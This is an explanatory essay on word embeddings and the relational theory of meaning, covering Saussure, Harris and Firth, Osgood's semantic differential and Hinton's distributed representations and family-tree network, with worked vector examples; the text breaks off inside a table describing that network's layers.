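# Word embeddings and the relational theory of meaning

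## Words as symbols and words as vectors

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model. The model learns the numbers from data, usually a very large amount of text, and words with similar meanings tend to end up with similar lists. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, begin by converting each word or piece of a word into such a list. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes an embedding as a point in a space with many dimensions, where the distance between two points measures how far apart two meanings are.

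Embeddings interest linguists and philosophers as well as engineers because they recall an older claim, made famous by the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. An embedding represents "cat" by where its list of numbers lies relative to the lists for "dog", "kitten" and "Tuesday". The individual numbers usually have no clear interpretation.

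Before embeddings became common, most language programs treated words as symbols. According to Jurafsky and Martin, symbolic methods dominated artificial intelligence and language processing from roughly 1965 until the early 1990s. The sentence "John hit Mary" can show how treating words as symbols differs from treating them as vectors. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton used it for a similar purpose in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), where he compared several ways of representing it.

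### The sentence as a symbolic expression

In Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers of the period, one obvious way to store the sentence is ((agent John) (relation hit) (patient Mary)). The agent is whoever acts and the patient is whoever the action affects. A shorter version, (hit John Mary), indicates each item's role by its position. Either way, as Hinton observed, the same symbol stands for John whatever role he plays. If the program also stores "Mary divorced John", the token John appears in a different slot.

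Rules then operate on these expressions. Suppose a program has a rule that lets it conclude (touched X Y) from (hit X Y), where X and Y are blanks that any symbol can fill. Given (hit John Mary), the program matches "hit" with "hit", fills X with John and Y with Mary, and adds (touched John Mary) to its store. The rule works equally well for two people whose names have never come up before.

If a programmer replaces "John" with "S17" and "hit" with "S42" everywhere, in both the rules and the stored facts, the program runs exactly as before and reaches the same conclusions under different labels. The spelling of "John" only helps human readers. A symbol, in this sense, is a token with no internal structure that bears on its meaning, and the rules that handle it depend only on which token it is.

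Logic textbooks follow a similar convention when they write the meaning of "dog" as DOG. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this "a pretty unsatisfactory model" and illustrate the problem with a joke by the semanticist Barbara Partee, in which the answer to "What's the meaning of life?" is LIFE′.

Two symbols can only be the same or different, so the symbols "cat" and "dog" are no more alike than "cat" and "Tuesday". Comparing spellings does not help, since "cat" shares more letters with "cut" than with "dog". Hinton noted that simple words with similar meanings do not generally have similar forms.

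### Semantic networks

If the symbols carry no information about cats and dogs, the program has to store it elsewhere, and programs often stored it in links between symbols. *Semantic Networks* (Sowa, 1987) defines a semantic network as a graph that represents knowledge "in patterns of interconnected nodes and arcs". Each node stands for a concept or a statement, and each arc is labelled with a relation. To store "John hit Mary", the program creates a node for the statement and draws three labelled arcs from it: "agent" to the node for John, "relation" to the node for hitting, and "patient" to the node for Mary. Other statements about John attach to the same John node.

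Many of these networks also arranged concepts in a hierarchy. An arc labelled "is a" runs from canary to bird, and another from bird to animal. The network then needs to store the fact that birds can fly only once, at the bird node, and the program can work out that a canary flies by following the arc upwards. The network has to record exceptions, such as the ostrich, separately.

M. Ross Quillian built an early computer model of memory along these lines. *Word Concepts* (Quillian, 1967) defines a word's full concept as every node the program can reach by tracing outwards from the word's own node, together with the relations among those nodes. Under this definition, the symbol "cat" is empty by itself, and everything the model stores about cats is in what the symbol connects to.

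A program of this sort can therefore find that cats resemble dogs, for instance by counting the neighbours their nodes share, but it needs a separate procedure to do so, which is a practical disadvantage. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and will probably then think it a little more likely that gorillas like them too. In a network with one unit for each concept, which they call a local representation, the natural way to record the new fact is to change the chimpanzee unit's connections, which leaves the gorilla unit's connections unchanged. Designers of such networks knew this and made generalisation possible by adding a mechanism, separate from the representation itself, that spreads activity from one unit to others that stand for similar concepts, so that facts about a concept's neighbours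 have a partial effect.

### Vectors, and how to compare them

A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is the length of the list. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. Nobody can picture a point in 300 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

The simplest way to turn words into vectors is to give each word in the vocabulary its own position in the list. The vector for a word then has a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else, which is why the name for it is a one-hot vector. With a vocabulary of three words:

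- cat = (1, 0, 0)
- dog = (0, 1, 0)
- Tuesday = (0, 0, 1)

In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the one-hot vector for each word is a list of 50,000 numbers, of which 49,999 are zeros. Like a symbol, the vector identifies the word and contains no other information. Krishna (2026), in a lecture at the University of Washington, introduces one-hot vectors as a way to write down discrete symbols. Çöltekin (2026), teaching at the University of Tübingen, says their main problem is that they have "no notion of similarity".

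To see this in numbers requires a measure of similarity, and the usual one starts from the dot product. Multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_N w_N

The dot product is large when both vectors have large values in the same positions. For any two different one-hot vectors it is 0, because their 1s are in different positions. The straight-line distance between them is also always √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, however large the vocabulary.

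As a measure of likeness the dot product has a weakness, which is that it favours long vectors. The length of a vector, written |v|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the entries are counts taken from text, common words have larger counts and hence longer vectors, so a common word would appear similar to almost everything. Dividing by both lengths removes this effect, and the result equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

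cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The numbers in a vector can take any value, so a vector need not be a single 1 among zeros. Suppose, as an invented example, that a learning procedure has produced cat = (0.8, 0.6, 0), dog = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Tuesday = (0, 0, 1). All three vectors still have length 1, and Tuesday is unchanged, but comparing the vectors now gives different results.

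| Pair | Cosine, one-hot | Distance, one-hot | Cosine, invented vectors | Distance, invented vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 0 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| cat and Tuesday | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| dog and Tuesday | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |

Real text yields similar contrasts. Jurafsky and Martin count how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near each of three words in Wikipedia. The counts, in that order, are (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information". The cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, and between "digital" and "information" it is 0.996. The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital", but cosine depends only on direction, which is almost the same for both.

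These vectors are unusually easy to read because each entry is the count for a particular word. Learned embeddings typically have between 50 and 1,000 entries, some of them negative, and few of the entries correspond to anything a person could name. The cosine formula compares the directions of vectors, so it tracks similarity of meaning only to the extent that the numbers in them do.

### The sentence as vectors

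To represent "John hit Mary" in vectors, a program can start with one vector for each word. If it then adds the three vectors, the sum doesn't show who hit whom. With John = (1, 0, 0), hit = (0, 1, 0) and Mary = (0, 0, 1), "John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John" both add up to (1, 1, 1). Better word vectors would not solve the problem, because addition gives the same result in any order.

One solution is to reserve a separate block of numbers for each role. "John hit Mary" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and "Mary hit John" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Hinton's 1986 proposal did this with three groups of units, one each for agent, relation and patient. The pattern of activity in each group represented whatever filled that role. For example, a unit in the agent group might be active if and only if the agent was male.

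Hinton acknowledged that because John the agent and John the patient now have different patterns, it is "not clear" how the system could identify both as John. In the Lisp expression, that identification is automatic. Hinton proposed also keeping one standard pattern for each concept, with a mechanism that translates between the standard pattern and the role-specific ones.

In exchange, vectors let a system apply what it has learned about one sentence to similar sentences. If "struck" lies close to "hit", then "John struck Mary" has nearly the same representation as "John hit Mary", and a system that responds correctly to one will tend to respond correctly to the other. The symbolic rule about touching covers "struck" only if somebody adds another rule or a link between the words. But the symbolic rule applies to every X and Y without exception, while generalisation from similar vectors is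 a matter of degree and can go wrong. Hinton and colleagues point out that when the items to be remembered are unrelated, the same effect is interference.

### Neural networks and learning from error

A neural network learns the numbers in an embedding. The network is a collection of small computing units, only loosely modelled on the brain. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, which sets how much that input counts, and passes a single number on to other units. Hinton (1989) notes in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that all the long-term knowledge in such a network is in its connections and their weights, so learning consists of changing them. The weights start out as small random numbers, so the network's first answers are useless. For each example, the training procedure compares the network's answer with the correct one, works out whether slightly increasing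 or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this a great many times. In a language model, the task is to guess the next word. Given "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every word it has, and the procedure adjusts the weights and the embeddings to make the word that actually came next more probable.

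A network can receive the word "cat" as a one-hot vector, and the list of weights leading out of the single active position is then the embedding of "cat". Hinton's 1986 network, which learned the relationships in two family trees, started from one-hot codes because they made all pairs of people equally similar at the input, so any similarity that appeared inside the network had to come from training.

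### Storage, source and meaning

Discussions of symbols and vectors often run together three questions that have separate answers.

A program may store a meaning as a symbol with links to other symbols, or as a vector. The comparison of Lisp expressions with lists of numbers is about this design choice.

Someone may write the stored content by hand, as with the rule about hitting and touching, or a procedure may extract it from text. Using vectors does not determine where the content comes from. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described words by how pleasant, how intense and how controlling people found them. One set of scores on these scales, which Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, puts "heartbreak" at (2.5, 5.7, 3.6). These scores form a word vector, but they come from human judgements about words, not from the contexts in which the words occur.

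Accounts differ on what makes the stored content a meaning. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) asks students what the word "red" means. They answer that it is a colour or mention wavelengths of light, and Kennington replies that a child needs none of this to pick out red things. On this view, a definition is no substitute for a meaning, and words like "red" depend on experience of what they apply to, a requirement called grounding. Quillian's definition of a full concept, by contrast, mentions only nodes and the relations among them. Quillian's model was entirely symbolic, so a relational account of meaning does not need vectors, and a change from symbols to vectors is not in itself an argument for such an account.

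An engineer often doesn't need to answer this last question. When Hinton described a unit that was active for the older people in the family trees, he proposed simply listing those people, to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understood what "old" means. The network performs equally well whether we list the people or say that the unit represents "old", but only the second description implies that the unit has a meaning.

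## The claim that meaning lies in relations among signs

Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics* (1916) is the usual starting point for the relational, or structuralist, theory of meaning. Saussure died in 1913 without publishing his Geneva lectures on general linguistics, and two colleagues put the book together, partly from students' notes.

### Saussure's argument

For Saussure, a sign joins the impression of a sound (the signifier) to a concept (the signified), both in a speaker's mind. The Latin word "arbor" joins a remembered sound to the concept of a tree, and actual trees are not part of the sign.

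Saussure's first premise is that the bond between a sign's sound and its concept is arbitrary. Nothing about the concept of an ox makes the French "bœuf" more suitable than the German "Ochs". He argues that words that imitate sounds are not a serious exception, because they are few and partly conventional themselves. French and English, for example, have different words for the sound of a dog's bark.

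The argument also needs the premise that a language does not label ready-made concepts. Arbitrariness alone is not enough, because labels for things that everybody already tells apart can be arbitrary too, as cloakroom tickets are. Saussure supports this second premise by comparing languages. If words stood for concepts that existed beforehand, he reasons, each word would have an exact equivalent in every other language. But French speakers use "louer" both for renting a house from someone and for renting it out, while German speakers use "mieten" for the first and "vermieten" for the second. Sanskrit has a separate form for pairs of things, so its plural excludes pairs, which the French plural includes.

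If neither sounds nor concepts come with boundaries, only the other signs in the language can determine where one sign stops and the next begins. Saussure calls a sign's position among the others its value. French "mouton" and English "sheep" can have the same signification, since both can refer to the animal, but they differ in value because English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat, while "mouton" covers both. Words within a language also limit one another. If French lost "redouter" (to dread), its content would pass to "craindre" (to fear) and "avoir peur" (to be afraid). Saussure concludes that "in language there are only differences without positive terms", but he limits this conclusion to the signifier and the signified taken separately. He calls their combination in a sign a positive fact.

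The examples show that neighbouring words affect how much a word covers, but they do not show that nothing was distinct before language. French and English speakers could share one concept of sheep and differ only over whether the meat gets its own name. Saussure's comparison with money also suggests a more moderate view. He holds that to know what a five-franc piece is worth, a person must know both how much bread it buys and how it compares with a one-franc piece. Yet two pages later he writes that the concept is initially nothing, only a value determined by its relations with other values. Readers can therefore quote him to support either the view that relations supply part of meaning or the view that they supply all of it.

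### Words used together and words that could replace each other

Saussure divides the relations between signs into two groups. Syntagmatic relations hold between signs that occur together in a sequence. Paradigmatic relations, which he called associative, hold between a sign in the sequence and signs absent from it. Mickus illustrates both in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* (2024) with the sentence "I am teaching". "I" and "am" are syntagmatically related, and "am" is there because of "I". "Teaching" is paradigmatically related to "writing", "dancing" and "fabulous", any of which could replace it.

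Saussure's associative relations were looser than paradigmatic relations. The French "enseignement" (teaching) brings to mind "éducation", which is close in meaning, but also "armement", which shares only an ending. Mickus credits the Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev with the narrower notion, in which words form a paradigm if they compete for the same position.

Both kinds of relation also hold between units smaller than words. In *The calculus of language*, Gastaldi and Pellissier (2021) repeat an example of Hjelmslev's in which choosing "p" or "m", then "e" or "a", then "t" or "n" gives one of eight English words, from "pet" to "man". The letters that compete for each position have no meanings of their own. Words that compete for a position do have meanings, but these need not be similar. Gastaldi and Pellissier point out that "girl", "sky" or even "sadness" can replace "boy" in a sentence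 and leave it grammatical, while "from" cannot. A single position mostly reveals a word's grammar, and it takes many positions to distinguish "girl" from "sadness".

### Harris's procedure and Firth's remark

The American linguist Zellig Harris developed a method for collecting and comparing such positions. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), he defined an element's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the other elements that occur around it. He called two words synonyms if they have almost the same environments, except mainly for sentences that contain both, as with "oculist" and "eye-doctor". "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some environments. Harris said that they differ in meaning, and that the size of this difference corresponds roughly to how much their environments differ.

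Two long environments are hardly ever word-for-word the same, so Harris's method builds up sets of interchangeable words in repeated steps. Mickus illustrates this with office hours. Only names of days are likely to fill the blank in "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", so the linguist groups these names into a substitution set. "University" and "library" then count as having the same environment in "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this Sunday", because Wednesday and Sunday belong to one set. The linguist can then put "university" and "library" in another set, which makes further environments comparable.

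Harris meant this as a way to describe language "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning", not as a theory of meaning. *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?* quotes the passage (Gastaldi, 2021). Much of Harris's work concerned sounds. The "k" sounds in "car", "doctor" and "key" are slightly different, and Harris grouped them as one unit of English because each occurs in surroundings where the others do not. With words, by contrast, shared surroundings suggest similar meanings. In both cases the method needs only a record of which sounds or words occur in which surroundings.

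Textbooks usually quote the British linguist J. R. Firth alongside Harris: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth wrote this in 1957 about the word "ass", in remarks such as "You silly ass!" and "Don't be such an ass!". He called the word's habitual combinations with words like these collocations, and counted them as one of its meanings. "Silly" and "ass" occur together but are not alike in meaning, so Firth was describing a syntagmatic relation, whereas Harris's comparison of "oculist" with "eye-doctor" concerns words that could replace each other. The two also disagreed about what a linguist may take into account. Firth looked for meaning at several levels, including collocation and the social situation (who is speaking to whom, and what they are doing), while Harris wanted a description that could do without the social situation.

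Later researchers took from both the distributional hypothesis, the claim that differences in meaning correspond to differences in the contexts in which words occur.

### Four claims about context and meaning

"Correspond" is a vague word, and people who accept the distributional hypothesis may believe any of the following:

- Context is evidence of what a word means.
- Meeting a word in context causes people to learn what it means.
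- A word's relations to other words are part of what its meaning is.
- A word's relations to other words are all that its meaning is.

The claim about evidence is compatible with any theory of meaning. Even if "oculist" means what it does because there are oculists, people will still write about oculists in connection with eyes and prescriptions. Gastaldi reports that the linguist Alessandro Lenci calls the claim about evidence the weak version of the hypothesis. Lenci's strong version is the causal claim that repeated encounters with a word lead people to form a mental summary of the contexts in which it belongs.

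The fact that people can learn a word from context does not show what its meaning consists in. Most people who know the word "quark" learned it from reading, but its meaning need not consist in the sentences they read, just as the location of Peru does not consist in the atlas where a pupil found it. A relational theory also does not require anyone to learn from context. The relations in Quillian's network, for example, came from dictionary definitions that people had coded for the machine.

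Discussions of embeddings often blur this distinction. In *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, Arseniev-Koehler (2021) sets out a range of readings, from the claim that meaning only correlates with patterns of use to the claim that meaning is those patterns. She describes the strongest reading as causal too, but someone could accept that meaning is a pattern of use and still think that people are born with some of it. She suggests a middle position, that meaning correlates with patterns of use and people learn part of it from them. This combines the claims about evidence and learning but leaves open what meaning is.

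People who claim that meaning consists entirely of relations among signs usually attach a condition. In *The distributional hypothesis* (2008), Sahlgren argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. In *The Differential Meaning of Models* (2025), Stine and Deitrick equate the meaning of a set of symbols with the relationships between them, but they are defining what "semantic" means in a computer model. They also hold that a sign stands for something only to an interpreter with some purpose. Both conditions make the claim easier to defend but less informative about what people mean when they speak.

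The success of embeddings doesn't decide between the four claims. Arseniev-Koehler notes that cosine similarities in well-trained embeddings correlate closely with people's ratings of how similar words are. This strongly supports the claim about evidence and shows that a machine can acquire something useful from context alone. But someone who thinks words get their meanings from the world would expect the same correlation if people write about similar things in similar ways. Testing the constitutive claims would require cases where the relations stay the same but the meanings differ, which raises the further problem of whether relations could single out one meaning for each word.

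According to conceptual role semantics, a constitutive theory from philosophy, the meaning of a mental state or expression is its role in inference. On this view, a thought is about bachelors partly because the thinker is disposed to infer "Sam is unmarried" from "Sam is a bachelor". Ned Block, in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), described a version in which meaning has two factors, an expression's role inside the head and its relation to the world. Gilbert Harman treated role as the whole of meaning but counted perception and action as part of that role. Neither version makes meaning consist wholly in relations among words, since that would require the role to include only transitions between internal states.

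A word's inferential role also differs from its distribution. "Every" and "no" appear in many of the same contexts, as in "Every dog barked" and "No dog barked", but anyone who knows that Rex is a dog will draw opposite conclusions from these two sentences. Text does contain traces of inference, because people write down arguments and contradict each other, and Piantadosi and Hill later relied on conceptual role to defend the idea that language models have meanings. Their defence depends on a model learning which conclusions follow from which sentences, and a list of neighbouring words is a poor guide to this.

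### Features instead of relations

The main rival to the relational theory is the feature theory, which takes a word's meaning to be a set of properties. "Dog" might mean something like animal, four-legged, domestic and able to bark. The two theories differ on what happens when the vocabulary changes. Suppose English speakers stopped using the word "wolf" without replacing it. The feature theory implies that "dog" would keep its meaning as long as its properties stayed the same. On Saussure's theory, the value of "dog" might change at once, because he holds that a change in a neighbouring term can alter a sign's value even if the sign's own sound and meaning stay the same.

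Osgood's ratings were an early way of writing features as numbers. Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum set out the method in *The Measurement of Meaning* in 1957, the year of Firth's remark. They asked people to place a word on seven-point scales between opposites such as good and bad, strong and weak, or active and passive. People's answers on many of the scales rose and fell together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis could reduce them to a few underlying dimensions. Three stood out. Osgood and colleagues named them evaluation, potency and activity, roughly how good, how powerful and how lively a thing seems. A word's scores on these dimensions are its coordinates, and the distance between two words is the ordinary straight-line distance:

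D(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)²)

Osgood's space resembles an embedding, but each of its numbers can be interpreted by itself. A high first score means that people find the thing good, and researchers could find that score for one word without collecting ratings for any other. If an analyst rotates an embedding space, every number changes but all the distances and cosines stay the same, so the information is in the words' positions relative to one another. Osgood's three axes are easy to interpret but capture only feeling, so words for quite different things will fall at the same point if people feel the same way about them.

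The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. The ends of each scale are words, so raters were in effect relating one word to a pair of opposites. In the 1980s, Hinton argued that the two theories can be combined, since a network may learn features because they help it predict relations.

### How structuralist are embeddings?

Researchers who build embeddings often justify them by saying that meaning is use, and that speakers use similar words in similar situations. Gastaldi thinks this misdescribes how the models work. The models have only text, with no record of the situations in which it was produced, and two words do not become similar by appearing together in that text. "My" occurs in 8,665 of the 316,928 short contexts around "house" in a large collection of American English, yet the cosine between the vectors for "my" and "house" is 0.04. "My" and "your" are similar because each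 can precede "house", and using one normally excludes the other from that position. Gastaldi also cites a study of latent semantic analysis, an older method that derives vectors from counts of words in passages. More than 99% of the word pairs that the method rated as highly similar never appeared in the same passage.

Gastaldi concludes that embeddings recover something closer to Saussure's picture of language, a system of positions and contrasts that individual speakers do not control. He explains how contrasts in text could relate to meaning with what he calls the structuralist hypothesis, which holds that the divisions among sounds and the divisions among ideas shape each other. A newcomer to English who cannot hear the difference between "plead" and "bleed" may notice that one goes with courtrooms and the other with blood, and so learn to separate the sounds. Conversely, having separate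 words for "river" and "stream" can lead someone to distinguish kinds of flowing water. If the hypothesis is right, text would reflect distinctions in meaning, and a model that finds the pattern in the text would recover some of them.

This is a plausible account of why the method works. It gives weaker support to a purely relational theory, because an imprint is evidence of whatever produced it, and part of what produced this one lies outside the text. Gastaldi leaves open what perception contributes. He also identifies a way in which embeddings fall short of structuralism. Saussure held that linguistic units are not given in advance and that speakers must work out where one stops and another starts, but a standard embedding method starts from text already divided into words.

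Arseniev-Koehler asks the more practical question of how far embeddings follow three structuralist premises: that language is relational, that a coherent system lies beneath varied usage, and that linguists can study this system as if it did not change over time. Embeddings are relational both in how a model learns them and in how analysts read them, because a vector is uninformative outside its own space. She argues that whether this makes meaning relational depends on what the analyst takes the vectors to be. An analyst who uses them only to measure stereotypes in old newspapers, for example, does not need a theory of meaning.

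Word embeddings apply the premise of coherence rather too thoroughly. The usual methods give "depression" one vector for both its economic and psychiatric uses, whoever wrote the text. They also describe tens or hundreds of thousands of words with a few hundred numbers each, which works only if the words share many regularities. An analyst who derives vectors from a finished table of counts gets a single snapshot of the language. A neural network's vectors keep changing throughout training, and the analyst chooses when to stop, so Arseniev-Koehler considers these models better able than Saussure's theory to connect a state of the language with its history. She adds that tracking change this way is hard in practice, because the vectors of rare words barely change and vectors may improve simply through further training.

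Structuralists after Saussure emphasised binary oppositions such as good and evil, and social scientists often look for these in embeddings by drawing a line from one word to its opposite. Arseniev-Koehler warns that the line partly reflects the analyst's assumptions. Gender measured this way matches people's ratings closely, but race matches them less well, which suggests that not every concept is organised around two poles.

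### Differences and similarities

Saussure's system consists of differences, whereas people usually interpret an embedding by finding the most similar words. In one sense this contrast is minor, because subtracting a cosine similarity from 1 gives a measure of difference. Stine and Deitrick remark that their definition of meaning works equally well with similarity or difference.

Difference alone is not enough to build a system of meanings. If signs were only distinct from one another, a vocabulary would look like a set of one-hot vectors, all equally far apart. Saussure's own examples assume more than distinctness. "Redouter" (to dread) and "craindre" (to fear) limit each other because they express related ideas, but "redouter" puts no comparable limit on "mouton" (sheep). His theory requires some differences to matter more than others, and graded similarity is one way to provide that.

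But a similarity score leaves out what the difference consists in. Take the invented vectors from earlier, cat = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and dog = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and add kitten = (0.936, 0.352, 0). The cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 0.96, and so is the cosine between "cat" and "kitten". Subtracting the vectors reveals that the two words differ from "cat" in opposite directions:

- dog − cat = (−0.2, 0.2, 0)
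- kitten − cat = (0.136, −0.248, 0)

A list of the nearest neighbours of "cat" shows which words are similar to it but not how they differ from it, though the vectors also record the differences. "Hot" and "cold", for example, fit many of the same sentences and so tend to have similar vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other gives the contrast between them, which is what would interest Saussure. Gastaldi goes further and treats similarity as a by-product, because the model finds dimensions that separate words, and words that few dimensions separate come out as similar.

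On Saussure's account, if English lost the word "mutton", "sheep" should take over its meaning. But deleting the vector for "mutton" from a finished set of word vectors doesn't change the vector for "sheep". That vector would change only if people began to write "sheep" for the meat and somebody retrained the model.

Mickus argues that language models are models of the paradigmatic axis, because for any context they assign a probability to each word that might fill the gap. These probabilities must add up to 1, so the words compete. Suppose that in some French sentence a model gives "craindre" a probability of 0.5, "redouter" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2. If "redouter" is removed and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 1, "craindre" rises to about 0.71 and the others to about 0.29. Probabilities barely change in contexts where "redouter" was never likely. The removed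 word's probability therefore goes mainly to the words it competed with, much as Saussure said its content would.

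## Distributed representations and the family-tree network

Hinton's argument for combining features with relations is based on a small neural network that learned who was related to whom in two families. The network stored each person as a pattern of activity over several units, so the argument depends partly on what this kind of storage makes possible.

### Local and distributed representation

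A local representation gives each concept its own unit, as in the earlier example of chimpanzees and gorillas. In a distributed representation, as Hinton and colleagues define it, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

A distributed representation uses many units for each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts. If a hundred units became active only for chimpanzees, the concept would occupy many units, but the scheme would behave like a local one with a hundred copies of each unit. In a distributed scheme, an active unit only narrows the possibilities to a set of concepts, for example all apes or all animals that people keep as pets. The combination of active units picks out a single concept because no other concept belongs to all the same sets.

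Distributed representations can encode more concepts than local ones with the same number of units. Six units that are either on or off can represent six concepts locally, one per concept, but they have 64 possible patterns. However, it is hard to represent chimpanzees and onions at the same time if both patterns need the same units. One solution is to give each role in a proposition its own group of units, as Hinton did for "John hit Mary".

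### What overlap gives and what it costs

When two patterns share units, anything the network learns about one concept also affects the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that six units represent four apes. The first two units are active for every ape, and each of the others is active for only one. (A realistic scheme would share those units too.)

- chimpanzee = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- gorilla = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0)
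- gibbon = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- orangutan = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1)

Each unit has a weight leading to an output for liking onions. The weights start at 0, and the output is the sum of the weights from the active units. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, a learning procedure adds 0.2 to the weight of each of the three active units. The output for chimpanzees rises to 0.6. The output for each of the other apes rises to 0.4, because each shares two of those three units. If the network then learns that gibbons don't like onions, and after that that orangutans don't, the procedure subtracts 0.05 from the weight of each active unit each time.

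| Output for liking onions | Chimpanzee | Gorilla | Gibbon | Orangutan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After learning that chimpanzees like onions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After learning that gibbons and orangutans don't | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The output for gorillas falls but stays above its starting point. Hinton and colleagues expect a person with the same information to react similarly, since liking onions now looks like a quirk of chimpanzees. If training on the three facts continues, most of the knowledge ends up in the weight from the unit that only chimpanzees activate.

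In the chimpanzee column, learning two true facts about other animals reduced a correct output from 0.6 to 0.4, and the network would need more practice on the original fact to restore it. This effect, called interference, comes from the same shared weights as the generalisation. Patterns at right angles to each other, such as one-hot vectors, avoid it completely, but then nothing learned about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas. Hinton and colleagues point out that, between these extremes, a network can store an item by changing many weights very slightly. The changes add up for that item but mostly cancel out for an unrelated one, because some help and others hinder.

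Whether overlap is useful therefore depends on which patterns overlap. If "gorilla" shared its units with "teapot" instead of "chimpanzee", the network would still generalise automatically from one to the other, but the generalisations would be wrong.

### "Distributed" and "distributional"

"Distributed" describes how units jointly represent concepts, whereas "distributional" describes information about the contexts in which words occur, however a program stores it.

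Hinton and colleagues simulated a network whose representations were distributed but not distributional, because the words had no context. The network linked the spellings of 20 three-letter words to their meanings through a middle layer of 20 units, each of which helped to represent many words. The experimenters chose each meaning as a random pattern over 30 units, giving each unit a one-in-five chance of being active, so meanings were similar only by accident. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

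The simulation also shows how damage affects a network with shared weights. Removing one middle unit made several words slightly less reliable without wiping out any of them. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a person with brain damage may see "peach" and say "apricot". In another test, they added noise to every connection of the middle units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. They then retrained the network on only some of the words, and the words they left out improved as well, because the retraining removed noise from weights that all the words used.

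Conversely, distributional information can be stored in a local representation. In a count from Wikipedia, for example, "pie" occurs 442 times near "cherry". A programmer could store this with one unit for "cherry", one for "pie" and a link of strength 442 between them. If the programmer instead writes all the counts for "cherry" as a list, the list is a distributed representation, because "cherry" now corresponds to many positions and each position is used for many words. Modern word embeddings are usually both distributed and distributional.

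### Two theories of meaning and two kinds of network

In 1986 Hinton matched two ways of storing concepts in a network with two theories of meaning. The relational theory suits a network that has one structureless unit per concept and stores all the relations in the connections. The feature theory suits a network that has one unit per feature and represents a concept as a pattern of activity over these units.

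Hinton found both incomplete. Feature theories deal with how similar concepts are to each other and which ones go together, but he complained that they "have little to say" about structured reasoning. If John and Mary are each represented by a bundle of features, there is no obvious way to represent who hit whom.

The network with one unit per concept can represent such facts, but it does not generalise without extra machinery. Adding a concept is also awkward, because it requires finding a spare unit that already has the right connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate that among a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to a particular set of six is one in a million. A distributed scheme avoids this search, because a new concept needs only a new pattern over the existing units.

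Theories of meaning are less closely tied to particular kinds of network than Hinton's description suggests. Saussure's theory is about signs in a language and does not specify how a machine or a brain should store them. Someone who thinks that relations define meaning can therefore still store words as patterns, as Hinton did in his network.

Several earlier networks had generalised sensibly, but only because an experimenter had chosen similar patterns for similar concepts. Other researchers used random patterns, which are easier to analyse but lack the similarities that make generalisation possible. Hinton wanted the family-tree network to learn its patterns by training on facts about the concepts.

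Hinton expected good patterns to make certain partial inferences, which he called micro-inferences, easy. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever the first person in a fact is old and the relation requires two people of the same age, as "has-husband" does in these conventional families. That unit can then activate the feature "old" for the second person. If the network learns enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too. This works only if Jane's pattern includes the unit that the micro-inference depends on, and a random pattern would include it only by chance.

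### The network, layer by layer

Hinton drew two family trees with 12 people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so each English person has an Italian counterpart. Colin and Charlotte, the youngest generation of the English family, correspond to Alfonso and Sophia.

Hinton turned the trees into triples of the form (person 1, relation, person 2), using 12 relations: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third. Hinton would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term, but it would have been larger and slower to train.

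| Layer | Units | Role | Connections from the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 24 and 12 | One unit for each person and one for each relation | none |
| Second | 6 and 6 | A learned pattern for the person and another for the relation | 144 and 72 |
| Central | 12 | Combinations of person and relation | 144 |
| Penultimate | 6 | A learned pattern for the answer | 72 |
| Output | 24 | One unit for each possible answer | 144 |

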